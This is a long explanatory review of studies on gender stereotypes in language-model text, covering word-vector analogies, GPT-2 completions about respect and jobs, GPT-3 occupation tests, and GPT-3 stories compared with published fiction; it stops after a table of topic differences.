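# Gender stereotypes in text written by language models: what the studies found, from early sentence tests to stories and hiring

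## What gender bias in generated text means and how it is measured

Gender bias in generated text is the tendency of a language model to give women and men different jobs, traits or amounts of attention, or to assume one gender where none has been stated. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. Researchers mostly agree that such differences exist, but agree less on which of them count as bias. Two groups can count correctly in the same stories and still disagree, with one reporting a bias against women and the other a bias in their favour.

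### From word statistics to sentences

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every token it knows, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the words that came next in its training text. If "she" followed "the nurse" more often than "he" did, the model will tend to write "she" there too, without a programmer having to write a rule about nurses.

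Much of that text contains opinions. Hafner's *Do language models have an issue with gender?* lists feminist blogs, health websites, corporate diversity statements, men's-rights forums and celebrity gossip among the sources. A model can learn from this mixture that a sentence beginning "women are" is likely to continue with a stereotype. Hafner does not consider this a malfunction, since the same mechanism produces every other sentence the model writes.

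How the program picks words from the model's probabilities also affects how often each gender appears. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If the program draws in proportion, about six stories in ten will have a "he". A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the share of "he" to about 69%. If the program always takes the most likely word, it writes "he" every time, so a slight imbalance in the training text can produce output that never uses "she".

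Researchers can measure gender bias by reading the probabilities a model assigns to words or by counting what appears in the text it generates. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) compared the probabilities that 16 models assigned to "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" and other endings after openings such as "The person who has testosterone is". This method gives exact probabilities, but only for the sentences tested. Most studies of stories instead generate hundreds or thousands of texts and count what appears in them.

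Later training teaches chat models to avoid the crudest continuations, but it may not remove the underlying associations. Science in School's *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, an article for teachers, cites recent work in which models show less explicit bias than before but still pair words in stereotyped ways.

Researchers had found such pairings before programs could write passable prose. They found them in word vectors, which are lists of about 300 numbers, one list per word, computed from the words that occur nearby in a large body of text. Words used in similar surroundings get similar numbers, and arithmetic on the lists can solve simple analogies. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors built from Google News. In these vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" resembles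 the difference between "king" and "queen", and also the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". The researchers then had a program generate 150 word pairs that differ in roughly the way "she" and "he" do, and asked ten American crowd workers about each pair. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs, including "nurse" and "surgeon".

The famous homemaker example is weaker evidence than it looks. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard code forbids the program to return any word from the question, so it can never answer "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". When the researchers lifted the ban, two standard versions of the method answered "doctor" and "computer programmer". This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, because without the ban the standard method also tends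 to answer the king puzzle with "king", and its accuracy on an ordinary analogy test drops from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues accept that the vectors carry human biases, but argue that analogies are a bad way to find them.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan ran a sturdier test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016). For each first name, they subtracted its average closeness to family words from its average closeness to career words, then compared male names with female ones. The male names were closer to career words, relative to family words, by 1.81 standard deviations. Psychologists call 0.8 large, but Caliskan and colleagues warn that their "subjects" are words, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for people. They also compared the femininity of the vectors for 50 occupation words with the share of women in each job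 in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. The word statistics therefore reflected fairly accurately who does which job, and it is not obvious that this should be called a bias.

### Four things called bias, and two kinds of harm

One measure of gender bias is how often each gender appears, such as how many of the doctors are women in a thousand stories a model writes about doctors. A single story can't reveal this bias, because there is nothing wrong with a story about a male doctor. Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, a suite of gender tests for chat models, suggests that current training methods may miss it because they are based on the model's behaviour on specific prompts and usually not on its output as a whole.

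Bias can also appear in how a model describes each gender. Even if half the doctors in its text are women, it may describe the women as kind and the men as brilliant. One test of this, in Pikuliak's suite, prompts a model to write reference letters and similar documents for men and for women, then counts words that earlier research had classed as stereotypically male or female.

Bias can also lie in the gender that a reader or a model assumes when the text doesn't specify one. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) gives the example "My cousin is a librarian", which makes many English speakers picture a woman, although neither noun specifies a gender. When a model repeats an assumption like this over thousands of texts, the shares of women and men in them become skewed. The assumption can also do harm in a single text, for instance when a chatbot refers to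 a user's doctor as "he" without knowing the doctor's gender.

Another kind of bias is unequal treatment in a decision, where the model recommends something about a person, such as whether a landlord should accept a tenant. To measure it, researchers change only the person's gender and check whether the recommendation changes. Hiring audits, which swap the name on a job application, are one example.

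A model can score badly on one of these measures and well on another. Pikuliak tested 12 chat models, running the commercial ones in March 2025, and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Stereotyping scores for characters invented to fit an occupation ranged from 0.57 to 0.84, but no model scored above 0.03 for the difference in acceptance rates between male and female job applicants. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and Pikuliak says he chose the thresholds that separate "healthy" from "critical" scores himself. Still, a model that writes stereotyped characters does not necessarily reject women's applications, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. The models were less even-handed when asked who was in the right in a quarrel between a man and a woman, often favouring the woman.

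Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm, and most follow the definitions in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). Allocative harm (the paper uses "allocational") arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Decisions can involve allocative harm, while shares, descriptions and assumed genders can involve representational harm, which can occur without any decision, as when a girl reads forty stories about clever boys.

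People often assume that stereotypes in generated text affect how people are treated. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* that if a model keeps linking some groups to a few occupations, those links may shape expectations about who suits a job, and so affect hiring. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it involves several steps, and counting how often a model's fictional nurses are women doesn't test any of them.

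### Equal shares, real shares and human writing

Judging whether a share is skewed requires a baseline, a share that would count as unskewed. Suppose that in an invented occupation, harbour assessor, 30% of real workers are women. A model writes a thousand stories about harbour assessors, and 45% of the assessors in them are women.

A researcher who expects equal shares will report that the model under-represents women by 5 percentage points, while one who uses labour statistics will report that it over-represents them by 15. If a third researcher finds that 20% of harbour assessors in published novels are women, the model is 25 points above human authors. All three results are correct, and more counting won't settle the disagreement, which is about what the stories should look like.

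Equal shares require no data and suit the view that fiction should not teach children that some jobs are closed to them, but they are less suitable for a story about nineteenth-century coal miners. A model that matched real-world shares perfectly would repeat every imbalance in the labour market, including those that discrimination helped to produce, even though these shares look more neutral. Kirk and colleagues, who compared an early model's output with American labour data, left open whether models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them. A model can exaggerate, reproduce or soften the real-world imbalance. In the harbour assessor example, 45% women softens it, while 15% would exaggerate it.

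Real shares also depend on which country's figures are used. Kirk and colleagues chose the United States partly because American sources made up most of the model's training text and partly because no other major country had sufficiently detailed figures. They note that official statistics leave out informal and domestic work, much of which women do. In tests of four models, *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the outputs matched neither real nor equal shares, though for gender and occupation they were closer to the real ones.

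Human-written text is the natural comparison for studying what changes when a machine takes over the writing, and some researchers have compared stories by the model GPT-3 with published fiction for that purpose. But how often people write about something doesn't always match how common it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave out what everyone expects. Whether models appear more biased than people can also depend on which human texts are used. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) looked at masculine generics, which are masculine forms used for people of unknown or mixed gender. One collection of human-written answers had less of this bias than every model in the study, while another had about as much as the models.

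A model can also write more women into every occupation while keeping the stereotyped ranking of occupations. Suppose it raises the share of women among harbour assessors from 30% to 45%, and among nurses from 88% to 97%. The average would suggest that the model favours women, even though the ranking still follows the old stereotype. Because of this pattern, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares each model's stories both with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine a job seems.

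### Reading gender from text

All these counts depend on deciding which characters are women and which are men, usually in too much text to read by hand. The most common evidence is pronouns. Researchers also use titles such as "Mrs", nouns such as "mother", and first names, which they look up in lists of names used mostly by women or mostly by men. In a story with several characters, they must also work out who each pronoun refers to. Coreference software does this automatically, linking every "she" to a person mentioned elsewhere in the text.

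Software that matches pronouns to characters can introduce the bias being studied. Consider "The surgeon told the nurse that she would begin the operation." A human reader knows that "she" is the surgeon. Cao and Daumé describe experiments with sentences about occupations in which people reliably identified the right person, while the programs mostly failed, usually by following stereotypes. If a program assigns this "she" to the nurse, the count loses a woman surgeon and gains a woman nurse, and the researcher wrongly attributes the resulting bias to the model that wrote the story. Pikuliak avoids this problem by using short prompts about a single character and simple rules for counting pronouns, but researchers can learn little from such tests about long stories with many characters. Most counts also omit characters whose gender isn't indicated by a pronoun, title or name.

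The method is otherwise fairly sound for fictional characters, since a character has no gender beyond what the text gives it. For real people, such as a chatbot's user or a job applicant, a name or pronoun supports only a guess. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI for *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. Sixteen used "they", five used "she" and three used "he", some of them alongside other pronouns. The sample is tiny and almost entirely white, but it shows that "she" does not always mean a woman. "They" may refer to a group, to someone whose gender the writer does not know, or to a non-binary person, and a simple count cannot distinguish these uses.

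Dev and colleagues name two resulting harms: misgendering, which means referring to someone by the wrong gender, and erasure, in which non-binary people are left out of the text or the categories. A study with only two gender categories cannot detect erasure, but there is reason to think it occurs. In sentences about hormones and anatomy, Hafner and colleagues found that some models gave words like "nonbinary" and "genderqueer" lower probabilities than unrelated nouns such as "windshield" and "pepperoni". They also cite a survey by Devinney and others of 176 articles on gender bias in language software, over 93% of which treated gender as having two values. Most of the studies of stories and hiring do the same, so their findings are about women and men.

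### Which harm a study has measured

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language software, all available before May 2020, and compared the authors' reasons for their work with their measurements. The reasons were vague or missing in 16% of the papers. In 32%, the authors gave no moral reason for concern and often wrote about system performance instead. The gap between reasons and measurements was widest for allocative harm. It was named as a motive in 21% of the papers, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

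In their work on word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that ranks the web page of a computer science student called John above an otherwise identical page by a student called Mary. They said the example was hypothetical, and they had measured only distances between words. Blodgett and colleagues quote the paper among those that justify such measurements by later effects that nobody has observed. They argue that researchers should treat a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself, rather than justify their concern by imagining its effect on a job application. They also ask authors to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

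Many papers have cited this advice, but it seems fewer have followed it. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 of them, or 82%, had no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Four in five dealt with gender. A count, such as 45% women, can still be accurate without a definition of bias, but readers then have to decide for themselves what to compare it with and what harm it implies.

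Pikuliak also suspects that published results are a skewed selection. Researchers who find no bias can keep changing the prompts until they find some, and journals prefer to publish studies that find bias. He does not measure how common this is, but if he is right, the published studies over-represent the prompts on which models do badly.

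## Sentence completions by GPT-2: respect and occupations

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a base model, meaning it was trained on a large body of text but not trained further as an assistant. It can't follow an instruction to write a story about a nurse; it can only continue a text it is given. To see how it portrayed women and men, researchers therefore gave it the start of a sentence, had it write many endings, and compared them. GPT-2 is long out of date, but two studies of its completions set the pattern for much later work. One introduced a measure that researchers were still using in 2026. The other reported two findings about women and jobs that seem to contradict each other.

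### Regard and sentiment

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten sentence openings. Five are about how other people see someone, such as "XYZ was known for" and "XYZ was described as", and the researchers call this the respect context. The other five are about someone's job, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", and make up the occupation context. The researchers replaced XYZ with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" or "the straight person", which gave them 60 prompts.

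One version of GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart", and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Two examples prove little, because a program that chooses its words partly by chance will eventually produce an offensive sentence. The researchers therefore needed a way to score thousands of sentences. The usual tool was sentiment analysis, software that rates how positive or negative a text is, but it works poorly for this task. Two popular programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, presumably because the sentence contains no emotional words.

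Sheng and colleagues proposed a different measure, which they called regard. It records whether a sentence would lead most people to think better or worse of the person it describes. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. According to the instructions for human raters, being a doctor raises regard, being an escort lowers it, and being a waitress has no clear effect. Being murdered by a neighbour leaves regard unchanged, because it happened to XYZ and reveals nothing about XYZ's character. For the same reason, being fired lowers regard but being laid off usually does not.

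By this definition, a model is biased against a group if its sentences lead people to think less of that group than of another. The measure therefore depends on how society ranks jobs. If raters respected nurses and engineers equally, a model that made every woman a nurse and every man an engineer would show no bias in regard, although most people would still call its output stereotyped.

To collect human ratings, Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2 write 100 endings for each of the 60 prompts and cut each ending to no more than one sentence. For every prompt they picked three sentences that a sentiment program had rated positive and three it had rated negative, 360 in all. They replaced the name of the group with XYZ to hide whom the sentence described, and had three people rate each sentence. The raters may still have been able to tell, since the paper's examples keep "her" and "his". The researchers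 dropped sentences that a majority of their raters found mixed or meaningless, which left 302.

The raters' scores for sentiment and regard agreed closely in the respect context, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means that both scores put the sentences in the same order. In the occupation context the correlation was only 0.70. Sentences about respect tend to contain adjectives that convey both sentiment and regard, while sentences about jobs are mostly neutral in wording, even when people look up to the job or down on it. The sentiment software's scores matched human judgements of regard less closely than the raters' sentiment scores did, with correlations of 0.69 for respect and 0.54 for occupations. Such software is therefore a passable measure of regard in descriptions of people but a poor one in sentences about their jobs.

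Human raters could not read everything GPT-2 wrote, so the researchers trained a program to judge regard automatically. They further trained BERT, a Google model for analysing text, on 212 of the rated sentences. On 30 sentences it had not seen, it agreed with the human majority 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the better of two sentiment programs. Because the test was so small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

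### Worse jobs for women, worse reputations for men

With this classifier the researchers scored 500 GPT-2 sentences for each group in each context. In the occupation context, with openings such as "worked as", sentences about women were negative more often than sentences about men. In the respect context, with openings such as "was known for", sentences about men were negative more often. Black people fared worse than White people, and gay people worse than straight people, in both contexts. Gender was the only comparison in which the direction depended on the opening, so these results don't establish whether GPT-2 was biased against women in general.

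Sheng and colleagues mention in a footnote that "prostitute" appeared frequently among the occupations. That one word may account for much of the low regard for women's jobs. The paper shows the results as bar charts, without significance tests, and does not report how much of the gap would remain if the word were left out.

A much later study hints at where the gap came from. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) applied a version of the same classifier to stories by OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The researchers told the model the gender and job of the person to write about. In the base model, stories about women scored slightly higher on regard than stories about men, by 0.20 standard deviations. The job mattered about ten times as much, with teachers, the highest-scoring group, 2.15 standard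 deviations above mechanics, the lowest. GPT-2, by contrast, had been free to choose the job. The two results would be consistent if GPT-2 gave women jobs that people look down on but did not otherwise write about women disparagingly. This is only a plausible reading, because the models are seven years apart.

The classifier was trained only on sentences built from a handful of fixed openings. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to apply to realistic text, where sentences vary more. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) says that the classifier and the people who rated the sentences may also have biases of their own.

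Other automatic scores are no more stable. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how much measured bias depends on choices that researchers often make without comment. They compared GPT-2's continuations of sentences about women and about men, using openings taken from Wikipedia. When GPT-2 added ten tokens, software for detecting offensive language scored the sentences about women 1.07 times as toxic as those about men. When it added 50 tokens, the ratio was 1.43. Changing the temperature could also reverse the direction of the toxicity result. Two sentiment programs gave different results for which gender GPT-2 treated more favourably. A high toxicity score did not always mean an insult, as one sentence about a bride counted as toxic because it described a crime against her. It seems wise to trust the direction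 of such results only when it holds across several tools, and to give their exact size very little weight.

### Many jobs for men, few for women

Kirk and colleagues avoided these problems by prompting GPT-2 to name jobs and counting the answers instead of scoring the sentences. They used the smallest version of the model because it was the most popular text generator on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with 526,000 downloads in May 2021. They also kept its default settings, reasoning that most people who downloaded it would do the same.

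GPT-2 completed "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a" 7,000 times each. The researchers then added a word for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political leaning, as in "The Hispanic woman works as a", which brought the total to 28 prompts and 196,000 completions. Another 200,000 completions came from prompts that began with one of 200 popular first names from five regions of the world. Software extracted job titles from the 396,000 sentences, but it failed on about 11% of those without a first name and 20% of those with one.

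GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men. Eight jobs made up half of its answers for women, compared with 16 for men, and 43 jobs made up 90% of the answers for women, compared with 66 for men. The most common jobs for women were waitress (14% of answers), nurse (11%), maid, receptionist and teacher. Together these five made up 41% of the answers for women, while the five most common jobs of American women employ only 17% of them. The five most common jobs for men in GPT-2's answers were security guard, manager, waiter, janitor and mechanic, which together made up 24%.

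The paper gives the real share of men in the top five jobs as 10% in its text, but the shares in its table add up to 14%. GPT-2 inflated the top-five share by a factor of 2.4 for women. For men, the factor is 1.7 if 14% is right and 2.4 if 10% is right. GPT-2's answers for women were more concentrated than its answers for men either way, but it is unclear how much more, if at all, it exaggerated the concentration for women.

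In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues repeated the test with XLNet, the second most downloaded text generator, and found the same pattern. Six jobs made up half of XLNet's answers for women, while nine made up half of its answers for men. "Maid" accounted for 27% of the answers for women. XLNet often returned nothing, so these numbers come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of sentences.

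Another appendix, which tests how the settings affected variety, fits less well with the main experiment. The researchers ran GPT-2 again with 1,000 sentences per gender for each setting. At the default settings, the top five jobs made up 21% of the women's answers and 17% of the men's, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment. GPT-2 also gave women more different jobs than men (250 against 228). Chance can't explain the drop in the women's figure from 41% in the main experiment to 21% here, given samples of this size. The researchers may have grouped or filtered the job titles differently, but they don't comment on the difference. The finding that GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs rests on the larger run and on the XLNet results, and I would not put much weight on its exact size.

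### The share of nurses who are women, and the share of women who are nurses

Kirk and colleagues then calculated the share of women among the people GPT-2 wrote about in each job, and compared it with American statistics for 2019. They could do this for 44 of its 50 most frequent job titles. For most of these jobs, GPT-2's share of women was close to the real one. Where it was off, it usually erred towards equality rather than exaggerating the stereotype. In jobs where women are less than a quarter of the real workforce, its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high. In jobs where they are more than three quarters, it was 6.5 points too low. GPT-2 overstated the share of women among mechanics and carpenters, for example, and understated it among secretaries and nurses. Exceptions included bus drivers, among whom it wrote too few women, and social workers, among whom it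 wrote too many.

GPT-2 therefore seems to have both softened and exaggerated occupational segregation. Both findings can be true because they concern different probabilities. One is the probability of a job given a gender, such as how likely a woman in a sentence is to be a nurse. The other is the probability of a gender given a job, such as how likely a nurse in a sentence is to be a woman.

The two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 working women and 1,000 working men, and a model writes 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 about men.

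| | Women, per 1,000 | Men, per 1,000 | Women's share of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses in the town | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Nurses in the model's sentences | 110 | 20 | 85% |
| Mechanics in the town | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Mechanics in the model's sentences | 4 | 30 | 12% |

In the town, 4% of women are nurses, compared with 11% in the model's sentences, so the model overrepresents nursing among women. Yet women make up a smaller share of nurses in the sentences (85%) than in the town (91%), because the sentences have five times as many male nurses but less than three times as many female nurses. Among mechanics, three extra women raise the women's share by almost nine points, though hardly any of the women in either column are mechanics.

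With equal numbers of sentences about women and men, the relation is

P(woman | nurse) = P(nurse | woman) / [P(nurse | woman) + P(nurse | man)].

The vertical bar means "given". The left side depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities on the right. If a model doubled both probabilities, the share of nurses who are women would stay the same, even though twice as many women became nurses. Comparing shares within each job therefore can't detect this kind of crowding.

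It is less clear why GPT-2 erred towards equality. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptions, so its training text may have contained more male nurses and female plumbers than one would expect from the labour market. They could not check this, but Thaler, Köksal and colleagues could in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), because they studied an early version of OLMo, whose training text is public. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with feminine words than with masculine ones. Overall, women were less common in the text than in the actual jobs, and the base model's output followed the text but leaned slightly further towards men.

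This finding counts against the idea that texts overrepresent female plumbers, though they may still overrepresent male nurses. It is not decisive, because it concerns another model's training text, and a "he" in a sentence about a plumber may refer to the customer. A simpler possibility is that a small model sometimes picks a job largely regardless of the gender in the prompt. This would put some men into nursing and some women into plumbing, which alone would pull extreme shares towards the middle.

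### Starting from the job

Kirk and colleagues specified the gender in the prompt and had the model generate the occupation. OpenAI's researchers did the reverse when they introduced GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. They gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability of masculine words, such as "man", with that of feminine words, such as "woman". Masculine words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations. They were especially likely for legislators, bankers, professors emeriti, masons and sheriffs. Feminine words were more likely for midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers.

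To measure the lean, the researchers divided the probability of the feminine words by that of the masculine words, took the logarithm, and averaged over all the occupations. Negative scores mean a lean towards men. GPT-3 scored −1.11. If the logarithms are natural, the masculine words were about three times as likely as the feminine ones for a typical occupation. When the prompts described the worker as competent, as in "The competent detective was a", the score fell to −2.14, or more than eight to one. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, close to the score without an adjective. GPT-3 thus tied competence at work more closely to men, at least with this pair of adjectives.

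In a separate test, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3 continue phrases such as "She was very" and "He was very" 800 times each. GPT-3 described women's looks more often than men's. "Beautiful" was by far the most frequent of the words more typical of women, with 158 occurrences, followed by "gorgeous" with 28. The words more typical of men, such as "lazy", "jolly" and "fantastic", had no common theme. Most words on both lists occurred fewer than 20 times, so individual words other than "beautiful" are weak evidence.

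Other developers repeated the occupation test on their own models. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model about three times the size of GPT-3 leaned male for 78% of 323 occupations, with an average score of −0.77. The two tests used job lists of different lengths, so the apparent improvement on GPT-3 is uncertain. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, points out that a strong lean towards men in some jobs and an equally strong lean towards women in others would average to zero. Its researchers therefore also averaged the size of the lean regardless of direction. They found no consistent link between a model's size and its bias, and small changes to the opening, such as replacing "was" with "is", changed the result.

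GPT-3's 83% and GPT-2's nearly realistic shares don't show that the bigger model was more biased, because the two tests were designed differently. Kirk and colleagues wrote equal numbers of prompts for women and men, then adjusted the results to the American workforce, which is 47% female. This removed any general tendency of GPT-2 to write about men more often than about women. The GPT-3 figure still includes any such tendency.

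Suppose the invented model writes three sentences about men for every one about women when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Its nurses are now 110 women to 60 men, so the women's share drops from 85% to 65%, even though the model's stereotypes haven't changed. For a job that it gives equally often to women and men, the women's share drops from 50% to 25%, and a test that starts from the job would count that job as leaning male. This arithmetic is only a guide, because the probabilities a real model assigns after "The nurse was a" need not agree with those it assigns after "The woman works as a", since it learned the two sentences from different texts.

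Researchers had distinguished between predicting a job from a gender and predicting a gender from a job before either study of jobs appeared. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) defines a score for each direction and argues that both contribute to bias in generated text. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) argues for giving the model a job and having it supply the gender, because a language has thousands of words for jobs and only a few for gender, which makes the measurement less noisy. That method works well for finding out which gender a model assigns to a nurse, but it would not have revealed that half of the women in GPT-2's sentences did one of eight jobs.

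### "The woman" or a name

Most of what Kirk and colleagues found comes from prompts that say "the man" or "the woman". When they used first names instead, the difference between the genders shrank. For European women's names, GPT-2's most frequent jobs were writer, consultant, journalist, nurse and teacher. For European men's names, they were writer, consultant, journalist, lawyer and producer. Waitress and security guard were no longer in the top five. Some stereotypes remained, as nurses and receptionists still tended to have women's names.

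The authors found this partly reassuring, since job applications usually carry a name and not the words "the woman". They also suggested a possible cause. GPT-2 made 4% of Buddhist men monks, which would require more than 70 monks at every Buddhist centre in the United States. But people rarely write "the Buddhist man" unless his religion is relevant to the story. The same may hold for "the woman". Someone who knows a woman well enough to describe her career will normally use her name, so completions of the fixed opening may partly reflect how people write about women they don't name.

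*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested Apertus-8B, a current base model, with the opening "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". Women's names led to "nurse" and "teacher" with high probability. Men's names led more often to "professional", followed by jobs such as soccer player. "Lawyer" leaned towards women, by about 60 to 40. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this opening is about ambitions rather than current jobs, but GPT-2's mild results for names clearly don't hold for base models in general.

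Other limits of the GPT-2 study are harder to overcome. It covers one small model and compares the model's answers only with American data. Over 90% of the prostitutes in GPT-2's answers were women, but the American statistics have no entry for that occupation. People also use the word as a slur, which may inflate its frequency. The main analysis covers only two genders. In a brief trial with "womxn", a spelling that some feminists use to include transgender women and non-binary people, GPT-2 either returned stereotypes such as "drag queen" or failed to treat the word as referring to a person. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) extended the study of free completions to nine newer models and to Italian, where most job titles have a grammatical gender. According to Gadhia and colleagues, it found that even models with later training reproduced gender biases and struggled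 with gender-neutral wording.

### Reflecting inequality or correcting it

Kirk and colleagues left open whether a model should reflect inequality or correct it, but they were sure it should not make occupational segregation worse.

Their results show that any answer to the open question has to specify which probability it concerns. GPT-2 kept the share of women in each job close to reality and sometimes corrected the imbalance a little. Whether it should have corrected more remains a matter of opinion. But it also concentrated women in fewer jobs than in reality, so it didn't meet even the modest requirement of not making things worse. The authors regard this crowding as the more serious bias. Real women are already more concentrated than men, with 44% of them in 20 occupations against 35% of men, and occupations dominated by women pay less than those dominated by men that require similar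 skills.

Correcting one probability does not correct the other. A model trained until half of its nurses were men might still make one woman in nine and one man in nine a nurse. Equal shares in every job would give women and men the same range of jobs, but that range could still be far narrower than the real one. A model can also overshoot. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* reports that later chat models write more women into stories about workers than either the labour market or popular stereotypes would suggest.

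## Stories by GPT-3 compared with published fiction

A completion of "The woman worked as a" contains little more than a job, while a story also has a plot, other characters and many small descriptions, all of which gender can affect. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, which could continue a sentence for a thousand words or more. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) compared the model's stories with passages from published books. Later studies of generated fiction cite its results and borrow its methods.

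### The same sentence continued twice

The researchers started with 402 books of contemporary fiction in English, including Pulitzer Prize winners, bestsellers, novels by Black authors and fiction from around the English-speaking world. They used a program called BookNLP to identify 2,154 main characters, defined as those in the top 2% of their book by number of mentions, with at least 50 mentions. For each character, they randomly drew ten sentences from the book's narration that named only that character and didn't contain "he" or "she".

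The researchers used these sentences as prompts, and GPT-3 continued each one five times at a temperature of 0.9, which gives fairly varied text. The version used, davinci, was a base model like GPT-2. This produced over 100,000 stories averaging about 1,500 tokens. For comparison, the researchers took the passage that follows the same sentence in the original book and cut it to the same length. Each story and its comparison passage therefore share a character's name and a starting situation, which makes the comparison fairer than one with novels in general.

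Because the prompts contained no pronouns, GPT-3 had to assign the character's gender itself, and it sometimes assigned different genders for the same prompt. One prompt, from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, is about someone called Douloti who understands some things and not others. In one continuation, Douloti is a "he" who doesn't care to understand and is content to know the facts. In another, Douloti is a "she" who notices another woman's sympathy for someone who has given up on life. One pair isn't enough to show that GPT-3 stereotypes characters, even if the contrast looks like a stereotype, because any two continuations of a sentence will differ somehow.

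Whenever GPT-3 had made the same character feminine in one story and masculine in another, Lucy and Bamman paired the two at random, which gave them 7,334 matched stories. They ran every analysis on all the stories and again on the matched ones. They determined a character's gender from pronouns, at least 75% of which had to agree. If a character had no pronouns, they used titles and first names in the full set and excluded the character from the matched set.

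### More men than women, as in novels

GPT-3's stories contained more masculine characters than feminine ones. The gap was slightly smaller when the main character was feminine. Masculine characters were also more common among characters referred to by pronouns, who tend to play larger parts than those who are only named. Passages from the published books showed the same imbalance.

Men also get more space than women in much larger collections of human writing. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) measured how many of the words describing characters in 104,000 books concern women. The share was a quarter to a third in books by men and much closer to half in books by women. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) found a similar imbalance in about 600,000 amateur stories from the fiction-sharing website Wattpad.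 Masculine pronouns were 1.24 times as common as feminine ones, and female writers favoured men about as much as male writers did. A model that learns to continue human text would probably write more men than women too.

The BookNLP software may exaggerate the imbalance a little. When Underwood and colleagues tested it on a sample of fiction, it found about 86% of the men and 83% of the women.

### Topics for women and topics for men

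Lucy and Bamman used topic modelling to compare what the stories were about. The program looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, such as "soldiers", "enemy", "camp" and "battle", and treats each group as a topic. It is not given a list of topics in advance, so a person reads the words in each group and names it, in this case "war". The program estimates what share of each story's words comes from each topic. Lucy and Bamman set the number of topics to 50, so the average topic has a share of 0.02, or 2%.

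They then calculated a difference score for each topic:

difference = average share in stories with a feminine main character − average share in stories with a masculine main character.

A positive score means that the topic takes up more of the stories about women. The table gives the topics with the largest scores.

| Topic | Some of its words | All stories | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
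| Life | really, time, feel, things | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Family | baby, sister, children, mom | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, hair, eyes | +0.007 | +0.006 |
| Politics | people, government, president | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | men, soldiers, enemy, battle | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer | −0.008 | −0.004 |

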